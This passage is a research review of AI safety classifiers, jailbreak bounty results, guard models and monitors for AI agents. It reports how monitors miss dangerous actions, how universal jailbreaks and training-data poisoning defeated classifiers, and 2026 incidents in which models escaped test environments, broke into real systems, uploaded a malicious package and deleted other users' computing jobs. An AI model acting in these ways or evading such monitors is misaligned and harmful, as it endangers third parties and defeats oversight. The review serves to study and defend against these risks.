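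The team also ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts against several versions of the system. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against the helpful-only model and 14% against a chatbot with ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers provided nearly all of the protection. The helpful-only model's rate was low, probably because participants had changed the questions so much that the answers no longer matched the rubric, even from a model that didn't refuse.

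This was the prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its results showed that classifiers could resist a large group of paid attackers, but not that they could do so in a product people would want to use.

### Automated tests and the public demonstration

The improved classifiers for chemical weapons refused much less of the harmless traffic. Sharma and colleagues tested them automatically by combining known jailbreaks into thousands of prompts based on ten questions about chemical weapons. They removed any prompt that failed even against a helpful-only model, and kept 5,681 prompts that used methods absent from the classifiers' training data.

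The system refused over 95% of these held-out attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them. An attack could count as a success here if the answer covered a quarter of the topics in an unguarded answer, so the classifiers faced a stricter standard than in the bounty programme. However, the team had chosen the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible in its own dataset, which may have raised the refusal rate slightly.

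The team trained classifiers of five sizes, and the larger ones were consistently more robust. Within families of open guard models, size had made little difference on ordinary test sets. It may matter more against disguised requests, which are harder to interpret.

Unlike a fixed set of prompts, human attackers can adapt to a defence. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to break a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by constitutional classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues reported in an update to their announcement that 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

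Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close, and it paid the four a total of $55,000. A high refusal rate on automated attacks was therefore a poor predictor of how long such a system would withstand determined people.

Two features of the demonstration made it easier than a real attack. An automatic grader quickly showed participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers to block attacks that had worked.

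The grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, including about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if the grader had worked properly. Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two participants who had stopped one level short.

### Four systems compared

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems using eight questions and nearly the same rubric scoring. They counted a jailbreak as a serious weakness if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives.

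| System | Guarded model | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 |
| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 |

The newest system had less than a third as many weaknesses per attempt as the last-generation one, but the counts are small. Suppose the two systems were equally weak. The newest system received 198,000 of their combined 893,000 attempts, or 22.2%, so each of the 14 weaknesses would have had a 22.2% chance of turning up there. The expected number is about three. The chance of one or none is

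0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15.

If the systems were equally weak, a split at least this favourable to the newest one would occur about 15% of the time.

All three later systems read the chatbot's answer together with the user's question, and the evidence for this change is better. Participants found eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts on these systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation. By the same calculation, a split this favourable to the later systems would occur by luck about 4.5% of the time. Both calculations treat the weaknesses as independent, but one skilled participant may find several related ones, so the real uncertainty is larger.

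Conditions also changed between programmes. The systems guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much for the first two, because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and shifted reward money from partial jailbreaks to universal ones. They also gave participants sample questions and rubrics, which should have made weaknesses easier to find.

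The last two systems may also have looked stronger than they were because participants no longer had to spend credits on each attempt and so may have made more attempts for every weakness they found. The team did exclude participants whose messages the classifiers rarely refused, since some were probably using the free access for other purposes.

The times taken to find weaknesses are even harder to compare. The only weakness found in the newest system took 30 hours, longer than the quickest find against each of the other systems. But the shortest of 13 times will usually be lower than a single time, even if the systems are equally strong.

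Four weaknesses in the last-generation system and one in the exchange classifier let attackers get answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. No jailbreak achieved this against the newest system. In the bounty programme, no one found a jailbreak of the two-stage cascade that got every question answered in detail similar to an unguarded model's. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks of it, with a lot of effort and automated tools, so the programme's result depended partly on who took part.

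Getting past a classifier can also make the chatbot's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy was 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack on the last-generation classifiers and 32.3% under another. An attacker following the answers would make many more mistakes. The gap between the two attacks worried the team because it suggests that people could find others that reduce accuracy less.

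### Later attacks

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, nobody had found a universal jailbreak of the newest system by January 2026. The next month, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks of both Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has broken the safeguards of every model it has tested, but it reports that some now take more time and expertise to break. It recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions as well as judging each one separately. An operator could then ban an account that repeatedly triggers the classifier, even if no single message reveals what the user is doing. The institute's own test accounts were exempt from such bans.

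Attackers may also target the training data. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* that a small, roughly constant number of bad examples could plant a hidden weakness that red-teaming might not reveal. Developers therefore also need to control who can change the data, including any AI systems that help prepare it.

### Harmless text that resembles harm

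Asking how to kill a frozen computer program is harmless, but the word "kill" also appears in threats of violence. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested how well open guard models handle such lookalikes. The test used 670 harmful prompts from three public sets, 500 ordinary harmless instructions and 250 harmless prompts that look harmful. None of the harmful prompts were disguised.

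The table shows the range of each model's recall across the three harmful sets, at a false positive rate of 1%. WildGuard is an open guard model based on Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model.

| Guard model | Recall with ordinary harmless text | Recall with lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.80–0.95 | 0.15–0.31 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.94–0.99 | 0.87–0.93 |
| WildGuard 7B | 1.00 | 0.98–0.99 |

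Both columns use the same harmful prompts, with the same ShieldGemma scores, but different thresholds. To keep false positives at 1%, the operator must set a threshold that only 1% of harmless prompts exceed. ShieldGemma scored some lookalikes so high that a threshold above them also let through most of the harmful prompts.

The exact figures are uncertain because 1% of 250 lookalikes is only two or three prompts, so a few unusual ones could change the recall a lot. But ShieldGemma's drop was large on all three harmful sets.

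Over the whole test, ShieldGemma had an AUROC of 0.939, which gives little hint of the problem. Because AUROC compares random pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, the overall value is an average over both kinds of harmless prompt. Averaged over the harmful prompts, ShieldGemma's AUROC was about 0.994 against ordinary instructions and 0.830 against lookalikes. There were twice as many ordinary instructions, which gives

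(2 × 0.994 + 0.830) / 3 ≈ 0.939.

Easy comparisons make up two-thirds of the average, which obscures performance on the hard ones. ShieldGemma's recall was only 0.304 at a false positive rate of 1% on the whole test. A 1% false positive rate allows seven or eight false alarms among 750 harmless prompts, and nearly all of these were probably lookalikes.

Performance at false positive rates below 1% also contributes at most 0.01 to an AUROC, so a classifier could in principle catch nothing in that range and still score 0.99. Llorente-Saguer recommends that researchers also report recall at a low false positive rate and describe the harmless text they used.

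The test does not show why the guard models differed so much, although the harmless requests in Llama Guard 3's training data probably helped it.

A test set can also contain accidental clues. Every prompt in one of the harmful sets ended with a full stop, while the ordinary instructions almost never ended with punctuation. Llorente-Saguer found that a rule based only on the final punctuation could separate the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99, and removed the punctuation before running the tests. A monitor trained on artificial transcripts of sabotage could learn a similar shortcut, which would work well until the monitor was used on transcripts from real work.

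### Why the attacks had to be scored

Over about a year of testing and retraining, Anthropic produced classifiers that refused far less harmless traffic and were probably harder to break. Skilled attackers could still break some of the later versions, but it usually took a lot of work.

Anthropic trained later classifiers on some red-teamers' conversations and kept other red-teamers' conversations for testing. It still needed new human attackers, because a developer who relies only on automated tests may fit the classifier to those tests. Cunningham and colleagues also found that faults in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, so they recommend testing the whole system as well as the classifier.

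Anthropic had to know when an attack had succeeded in order to pay participants, compare systems and find the attacks its classifiers had missed. It used the helpful-only model's answers as the standard. Even so, some participants earned points for answers of little practical use. A developer could test a control monitor in a similar way if the developer set up the sabotage tasks and could check whether the harm had been done.

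## Adoption by developers and laboratories

Anyone can download an open guard model and run it privately, so published figures give only a rough idea of how many developers use one. Anthropic and OpenAI have said more about the classifiers they use with their own models, but outsiders can verify little of this information.

### Open guard models

Developers still download Llama Guard in large numbers, even though Meta seems to have stopped developing it. Hugging Face counted about 155,000 downloads of Llama Guard 4 in a month, and Meta's page for the older Llama Guard 3 8B showed 61,673 in a month as of June 2026. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page showed 5,595 monthly downloads for the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard as of August. LM Studio, an application for running models on a personal computer, lists about 8,200 downloads of the smaller version on its *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*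 page. Google distributes ShieldGemma through Hugging Face and Kaggle, another site where developers share models.

Download counts are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts requests for particular files in each model's repository, which for many models means a small configuration file. A test script that downloads the model onto a fresh machine every night would add about 30 downloads a month, while a company that downloaded it once and used it to check a billion messages would add one. The count also leaves out anyone who uses a copy on a cloud service.

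Several cloud services offer these models. Cloudflare hosts Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B for $0.484 per million tokens read and $0.03 per million written. According to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, Llama Guard 4 joined the company's service in May 2025. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, the chip company Groq is the only provider of the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, at $0.075 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written.

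Checking a million texts of 1,000 tokens each, including the policy, would cost about $484 with Llama Guard 3, which writes only about three tokens per text. If gpt-oss-safeguard wrote 200 tokens per text, it would cost $135, of which $75 is for reading and $60 for writing. This reasoning model is larger and writes more, but it is cheaper here because the two hosts set such different prices. Either sum is small for a company with that much traffic. The hosts' listings do not show which companies pay for these models.

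OpenAI worked for months with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit, to find out what developers needed from gpt-oss-safeguard, test the model and write documentation. ROOST also set up a community where safety staff and researchers compare ways of using open models. The chat platform Discord, the moderation company SafetyKit and the consultancy Tomoro tested gpt-oss-safeguard early and helped OpenAI revise it. Their involvement does not show that any of these companies later used the model on live traffic.

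### Classifiers around the laboratories' own models

Anthropic described its constitutional classifiers in January 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 with them in May. The classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require these safeguards, but it could not rule this out.

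It is less clear when Anthropic began relying on the newer system that combines a probe with a classifier. Anthropic called it production-grade in January 2026, but its month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic was only a shadow deployment. The trial is good evidence that the system could handle the traffic, but not that it had replaced the earlier classifiers.

Anthropic has since added classifiers for hacking. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), these scan the inputs and outputs of its generally released models in real time and block activities such as writing malware. Organisations that test the models' hacking abilities, and some early-access partners, receive versions with weaker safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to selected partners, runs without the cyber safeguards.

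OpenAI uses its Safety Reasoner in the safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. In the second stage of the biology check, the tool classifies the chatbot's output using a detailed taxonomy, and the category determines how the system responds. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it treated the model as highly capable in biology under its Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards before models at that level are released.

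The laboratories have strong reasons to run misuse classifiers. If a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, the user can publish a screenshot showing whose product failed. The laboratories' safety frameworks make protection against such failures a condition of release. The classifiers also require less computing than they once did, adding only about 1% by Anthropic's estimate. Smaller companies can use published weights without paying for training, and Meta included Llama Guard 3 by default in its reference software for Llama 3.1.

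### Prompted monitors for agents

To monitor agents, developers have mostly prompted general models. Martin and Roger described this as typical in May 2026, when Martin was in Anthropic's fellowship programme and Roger worked at the company. They cite three deployments: those described in Anthropic's *Sabotage risk report: Claude Opus 4.6* and OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, and the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Three examples from two companies are limited evidence that this is typical, although both companies run agents on a very large scale.

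Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the most detail. Claude Code normally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, and users approved 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 takes over the decision. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no check. Sonnet checks most other actions before they run, in two stages:

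1. It answers yes or no to whether the action should be blocked, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
2. If the answer is yes, it receives the same prompt with an instruction to reason carefully, and decides again.

The monitor, Sonnet, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the monitor to approve an action, and the results because they might contain instructions planted by an attacker. When Anthropic restored both, the monitor did worse on a test of real dangerous actions.

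The table shows error rates from Anthropic's tests on 10,000 tool calls from employees' sessions, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 machine-generated attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Generated leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it also let dangerous actions through more often. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

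In most of the misses Anthropic examined, Sonnet identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the record of earlier changes. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

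When Sonnet blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. If each false alarm ended the session instead, and errors were independent, the share of harmless 100-action sessions that ended early would be

1 − (1 − 0.004)^100 ≈ 33%.

Anthropic stops the agent and turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that the monitor is on by default for users on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, who can turn it off. Enterprise customers and those on cloud platforms still had to turn it on, but Anthropic planned to make it the default for them too and to stop charging for the monitor's computing. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* draws on interviews with teams at the robotics company Nuro and the payroll company Gusto, among others. It also reports that Claude works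 nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

Convenience probably explains much of this adoption, since auto mode saves people from approving commands by hand. Anthropic tuned the monitor to catch overeager agents and honest mistakes, because it had examples of both. It expects the same blocks to stop an agent with goals of its own, but had not seen such an agent when it described the design.

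### Monitoring after July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment during an evaluation. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems, and later found a fourth. The models were meant to practise hacking on a simulated target, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour reckless. It found no evidence that they had goals beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight, so the incidents do not look like sabotage.

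Anthropic had paid little attention to such tests. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The blog ai.rud.is (2026), in a commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, gives the sampling rate as 0.2%. The first three incidents involved six runs. If Anthropic sampled whole runs at random, its chance of picking at least one of them was

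1 − (1 − 0.002)^6 ≈ 1.2%.

The same commentary describes an employee's agent that ran outside both logging and monitoring. One of its sub-agents deleted a large number of computing jobs, which people discovered only because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. The system blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic installed a similar classifier in its higher-risk training environments, with changes to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it. The company also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

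According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's new tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and trigger an automatic pause if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. An agent can do a lot in half an hour, so these tools seem better suited to limiting an incident than to preventing one.

Anthropic ran a cascade over about 481 million transcripts to look for further incidents. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. Claude found the same four incidents, but no others as severe.

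Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents:

| System | Result |
|---|---|
| New blocking monitors | Caught this kind of behaviour reliably |
| Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Would have blocked all three |
| Auto mode's monitor | Would have blocked two |
| New after-the-fact monitors that read the agent's reasoning | Would have caught two |

The cyber classifiers, which Anthropic built to stop misuse, did better than a monitor designed for agents. However, the assigned exercises involved hacking, so a classifier that blocks hacking might have stopped the authorised part of the work too. This weakens the result as evidence for using misuse classifiers as monitors.

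The monitors that read Mythos 5's reasoning missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. The model uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model wrote throughout that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

### Why developers prompt their monitors

Anthropic calls its new blocking monitors "classifiers", but it also uses that word for the prompted Sonnet model in auto mode, so the name does not show whether it trained the monitors specially. Martin and Roger give one advantage of prompted monitors in general, which is that they need no special training data, and any fuller explanation is inference.

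Real examples are scarce. Anthropic had only 52 for its main test of auto mode, whereas Meta trained the first Llama Guard on about 10,500 labelled pairs. But Anthropic could presumably generate training examples, since it trained its constitutional classifiers on generated conversations and generated 1,000 data leaks to test auto mode. The shortage may be a bigger obstacle to checking whether the training worked than to the training itself.

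General models were also good enough to use in a product. Prompting a general model suits Anthropic's auto mode because each company can list its own trusted servers and add its own rules. The main weakness is a repeated mistake about consent, which rewriting the prompt did not fix. Special training might correct such a consistent error if Anthropic could collect enough cases.

Weak incentives better explain why monitoring covered so little before July. Outsiders would not normally see what an agent did in a company's internal test, and Anthropic and OpenAI both added monitoring within weeks of the incidents becoming public. But weak incentives do not explain why auto mode uses a prompted model, since customers would notice if that product blocked harmless work or deleted their files.

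The most likely main reason for using general models as monitors, instead of specially trained ones, is that general models are good enough, followed by the scarcity of training data. Special training would be most valuable when a developer can trust only an older, weaker model. This did not apply to Anthropic's auto mode, which was mainly guarding against overeager agents and mistakes, so Anthropic could use one of its own capable recent models as the monitor.

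## Guard models applied to the actions of agents

Developers mostly monitor agents by prompting general-purpose models, but they could also give an agent's transcript to a guard model trained on chat. Several research teams tried this in 2026 and found that the guards usually missed the harm unless it was explicit in the text.

Suppose a company requires a manager to approve any purchase over $1,000. An employee's agent orders five chairs for $900 on Monday and five more for $900 on Tuesday. Each order is within the limit, but together they get around it. A guard that checks one order at a time would find nothing to flag. Even with both orders in its input, it would need access to the rule and have to add up the amounts, because neither order looks harmful.

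### Harmful tasks split into ordinary steps

For *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built 2,653 tasks that each divide a harmful aim, such as leaking data or installing a back door, into steps that resemble debugging or maintenance. In a typical task, the agent can only fix a failing program by filling the blanks in a file with something harmful. The team ran candidate tasks in sealed environments, then used language models and human reviewers to remove unsuitable ones.

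Four guard models received the first step of each task, then the first two, and so on. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each guard flagged.

| Guard model | First step | Two steps | Three steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.11 | 11.61 | 22.04 | 27.03 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 2.30 | 5.28 | 11.46 | 16.59 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1.36 | 3.58 | 9.52 | 15.30 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.87 | 3.51 | 10.32 | 16.21 |

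Every task was harmful, so these figures measure recall. The paper reports no false positive rate for comparison. The guards may detect the plan better when given more steps, or they may simply flag longer texts more often.

The three Qwen3Guard models had similar scores, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the models were limited by their training data rather than their capacity. Llama Guard 3 fits this explanation, since it flagged 11 points more than a Qwen3Guard model of the same size. But the guards may also have had different thresholds for calling a text unsafe, and the paper reports only their verdicts.

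The guards read only descriptions of the tasks, not the agents' actions. In a separate test, a Gemini model judged the agents' transcripts. When the agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder, the judge found harmful behaviour after the first step in 23% to 34% of tasks, depending on the agent software. The judge was given the harmful aim in advance, which made harm much easier to detect. Still, the result suggests that an agent's actions may reveal harm before the user's instructions do.

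*AgentHazard* also tests misuse, because the harmful aim comes from the user. It provides good evidence that chat guards filter disguised requests poorly, but only indirect evidence about how they would perform as control monitors.

### Harmful content and unsafe tool use

In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) gave guards whole transcripts and separated two kinds of evidence. The first is harmful content, which appears directly in a request or an action. The second is unsafe tool use, an action that doesn't fit the permission, instruction or tool behind it. In their example, a user asks an agent to check an invoice and the agent pays it. The vendor and the amount are correct, but the user never authorised a payment.

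Each kind was tested separately on matched pairs of transcripts. In each of the 258 pairs for harmful content, the scenario and tools were the same, but only one agent produced something harmful. In one pair, a user asks how to modify a drone for aggressive use, and one agent explains how while the other declines.

In each of the 180 pairs for unsafe tool use, every message and the final action were identical, and only the description of the tool that the agent called differed. In one pair, the agent passes a user's name and password to a login tool. The safe version labels the two fields "username" and "password", and the unsafe version labels them "u" and "p" with no explanation.

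Jiao and Anderson then measured how often a guard gave the unsafe transcript the higher score, counting a tie as half, so guessing would give 0.5. All three guards scored above 0.7 on harmful content but at chance or below on unsafe tool use.

The guards' internal states contained more information than their verdicts. At each layer, Jiao and Anderson took the activations h⁺ for the unsafe transcript and h⁻ for the safe one, and computed the average direction from safe to unsafe:

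v = Σ(h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖Σ(h⁺ − h⁻)‖, summed over the pairs.

The score of a new transcript is v · h, which measures how far its activations h lie in the direction v. On pairs not used to compute v, this score ranked the tool-use transcripts correctly up to 94% of the time with activations from the guards. It reached 98% with activations from general models, so guard training was not needed to create the signal. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker near the last layer, from which a guard produces its verdict.

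The directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were nearly at right angles, and each ranked the other's pairs less accurately than its own. A guard that gets better at detecting harmful content may therefore not improve at detecting unsafe tool use.

The tool-use pairs, however, are a narrow test. A reasonable reviewer might not consider a login unsafe just because a field is called "p", and nobody reran the agents to see whether anything went wrong. In a control, Jiao and Anderson damaged the description of a tool that the agent never called, and the internal score stayed close to chance. The models therefore detected a fault in the tool that the agent used, which is less than detecting a dangerous action.

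Jiao and Anderson also tested the guards on six collections of agent transcripts covering a wider range of harms. They compared the guards with classifiers that used the activations of an ordinary Qwen3 4B model as it processed the transcript. The simplest classifier was a linear probe on one layer, and another combined several layers. The table gives average macro-F1 in per cent. Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 for unsafe transcripts and the F1 for safe ones. On a balanced set, a guard that labels everything safe gets about 33.

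| System | Standard threshold | Threshold tuned to each collection | Collection absent from the probes' training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 38.4 | 54.4 | 40.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 52.2 | 60.9 | 51.8 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 62.3 | 65.5 | 61.1 |
| Linear probe | 80.7 | – | 62.6 |
| Multi-layer classifier | 86.2 | – | 65.7 |

Qwen3Guard classified nearly everything as safe, and its recall on one collection was below 1%. Tuning the threshold raised its average by 16 points, so part of the failure came from using a threshold chosen for chat. Even with the tuned threshold, it did worse than AgentDoG, a guard trained on agent transcripts.

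Training on similar transcripts seems to have mattered more than reading activations. Jiao and Anderson fine-tuned the whole Qwen3 model on the same data, and its ordinary output averaged about 84, between the scores of the two classifiers that read activations. On collections the classifiers had not been trained on, the multi-layer classifier's lead over AgentDoG fell from 24 points to less than five, and a simple probe on a Llama model fell behind AgentDoG.

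These classifiers have a practical advantage over Anthropic's probe because they read the activations of a separate model. A developer needs only the text of the transcript and can choose a model they trust.

### Guards trained on agent steps

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has released several guards trained on synthetic agent transcripts. For *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), its team chose a source of risk, a way for the agent to fail and a resulting harm for each transcript. A language model planned the task, and the pipeline then produced a full transcript in which the agent handled the risk either safely or unsafely. GPT-5.4 wrote reasoning that led to the correct verdict.

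The team then reduced this pool to about 1,000 examples. They estimated the change to the model's parameters that would make it more likely to recognise risks, and scored each example by how closely training on it would match that change:

score = g_example · g_guard.

Here g_example is the gradient from the example and g_guard is the gradient for the desired behaviour. The team kept the examples with the highest scores.

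The next table shows results, in per cent, on two sets of transcripts, R-Judge and ATBench. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall, using ATBench's counts of 497 unsafe and 503 safe transcripts.

| Model | Recall, R-Judge | Recall, ATBench | False positive rate, ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.1 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 58.8 | 30.9 | 17 |
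| Qwen3Guard | 5.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, before training | 81.9 | 20.7 | 29 |
| AgentDoG 1.5 4B | 93.7 | 80.3 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 87.1 | 40 |

Before training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 flagged safe ATBench transcripts more often than unsafe ones. After training on about 1,000 examples, it performed almost as well as GPT-5.4, but it missed a fifth of the unsafe transcripts and wrongly flagged about a third of the safe ones. A second version of the same size missed 24% of the unsafe transcripts and wrongly flagged about 19% of the safe ones.

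ATBench also favours AgentDoG 1.5, because its training data came from an expanded version of the pipeline that produced ATBench. Another group made R-Judge, and the general model already did fairly well on it.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard to check each tool call before it runs, as well as finished transcripts. The training data includes branches that share exactly the same history but differ in what the agent does next. For example, after opening a document that contains an instruction planted by an attacker, the agent obeys it in one branch, refuses in another, and in a third points out the instruction and carries on safely with the user's task. A separate harmless transcript uses the same set of tools, so the guard cannot learn that a particular tool is always a bad sign.

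The team fine-tuned the guard on 3,000 examples, after which it judged 91.1% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. They then used reinforcement learning on another 4,000 examples and gave more weight to whichever class was doing worse. Leaving aside a target gap and a cap, the weight for a class was

ω = 1 + λ · max(d, 0),

where d is how far its accuracy trailed that of the other class. This raised accuracy on safe cases to 78.4% and lowered it on unsafe ones to 86.4%.

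StepGuard's results on individual tool calls come from TS-Bench, a test set introduced in *ToolSafe* (2026). One part contains instructions planted by attackers, and the other contains openly harmful requests. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Model | Planted instructions | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.0 | 77.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, general model | 72.6 | 65.9 |
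| StepGuard 4B | 93.0 | 75.2 |

The chat guards failed on planted instructions but did better than StepGuard on harmful requests, so chat training can still help with agents when the harm is explicit. Zheng and colleagues added 1,000 examples of harmful intent from another guard's dataset to StepGuard's training. Its F1 rose by 7.8 points on harmful requests and fell by only 0.2 on planted instructions. This fits Jiao and Anderson's finding that the two kinds of evidence are largely separate.

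Chat guards' exact scores on agent transcripts are unreliable. *AgentDoG 1.5* reports an F1 of 56.7% for Llama Guard 3 on R-Judge, while *StepGuard* reports 10.5%, perhaps because the teams formatted the transcripts differently. In both papers, Llama Guard 3 does much worse than guards trained for agents.

Zheng and colleagues also used StepGuard to guard a working agent. On AgentDojo, a test with planted instructions, the attack success rate fell from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On the harder AgentDyn, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, and task completion fell from 73.3% to 66.7%. The trade-off was worst on AgentHarm, where users ask for harmful actions. The score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. Each check took about 0.6 seconds, and checks made up 7%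 of the total time on AgentDojo.

The team's most independent test used 100 transcripts from an NVIDIA dataset, which people labelled by what the agent had done. StepGuard caught 44 of the 50 unsafe transcripts and wrongly flagged 12 of the 50 safe ones. If one transcript in 1,000 were unsafe, these rates would produce

(0.24 × 999) / (0.88 × 1) ≈ 272

false alarms for every real case. The sample is small and half of the safe transcripts contained an attack, so ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms.

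### Duties an agent leaves undone

An agent can also cause harm by leaving something out. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added a "remember me" option to a website's login. The option worked, and no single action in the transcript was forbidden, but the agent never made the server reject expired sessions, so an old session could still give someone access.

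This Feng leads a different team from the one behind *AgentHazard*. Feng's team examined programs that two agents had written and that passed their functional tests. GPT-5.6 Sol attributed the security failures to forbidden actions, missing safeguards or both. For the agent based on GLM-5.3, 57% of the runs lacked a required safeguard and 30% contained a forbidden action. A model alone assigned these labels, so the percentages are approximate.

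The team then built ObligationBench from 240 real transcripts of programming agents. Half contain one to five unfulfilled duties, such as deleting an unencrypted copy of private data, and the other half contain none. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the labels and two experienced engineers corrected them. The table gives three percentages for each model: the duties it found, the 120 incomplete transcripts for which its list was exactly right, and the 120 complete transcripts for which it invented a duty.

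| Model | Duties found | Exact lists | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 5.6 | 0.8 | 16.7 |
| AgentDoG 1.5 4B | 1.8 | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 15.3 | 0.8 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.0 | 9.2 | 20.8 |
| ObligationGuard 8B | 57.5 | 21.7 | 10.8 |

The existing guards had learned to give verdicts rather than list missing actions, so their scores partly reflect an unfamiliar output format. The results for AgentDoG 1.5 show that training a guard on agents does not automatically teach it to detect missing actions. Even strong general models missed about half of the duties.

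Feng and colleagues made ObligationGuard by fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on 40,000 synthetic transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol first wrote 10,000 templates, each with a task, its safety requirements and the duties the agent would neglect. It then wrote transcripts to match, so the labels were set in advance. A model trained on the same number of examples written without templates did worse, finding 45.4% of duties and getting 8.3% of lists exactly right.

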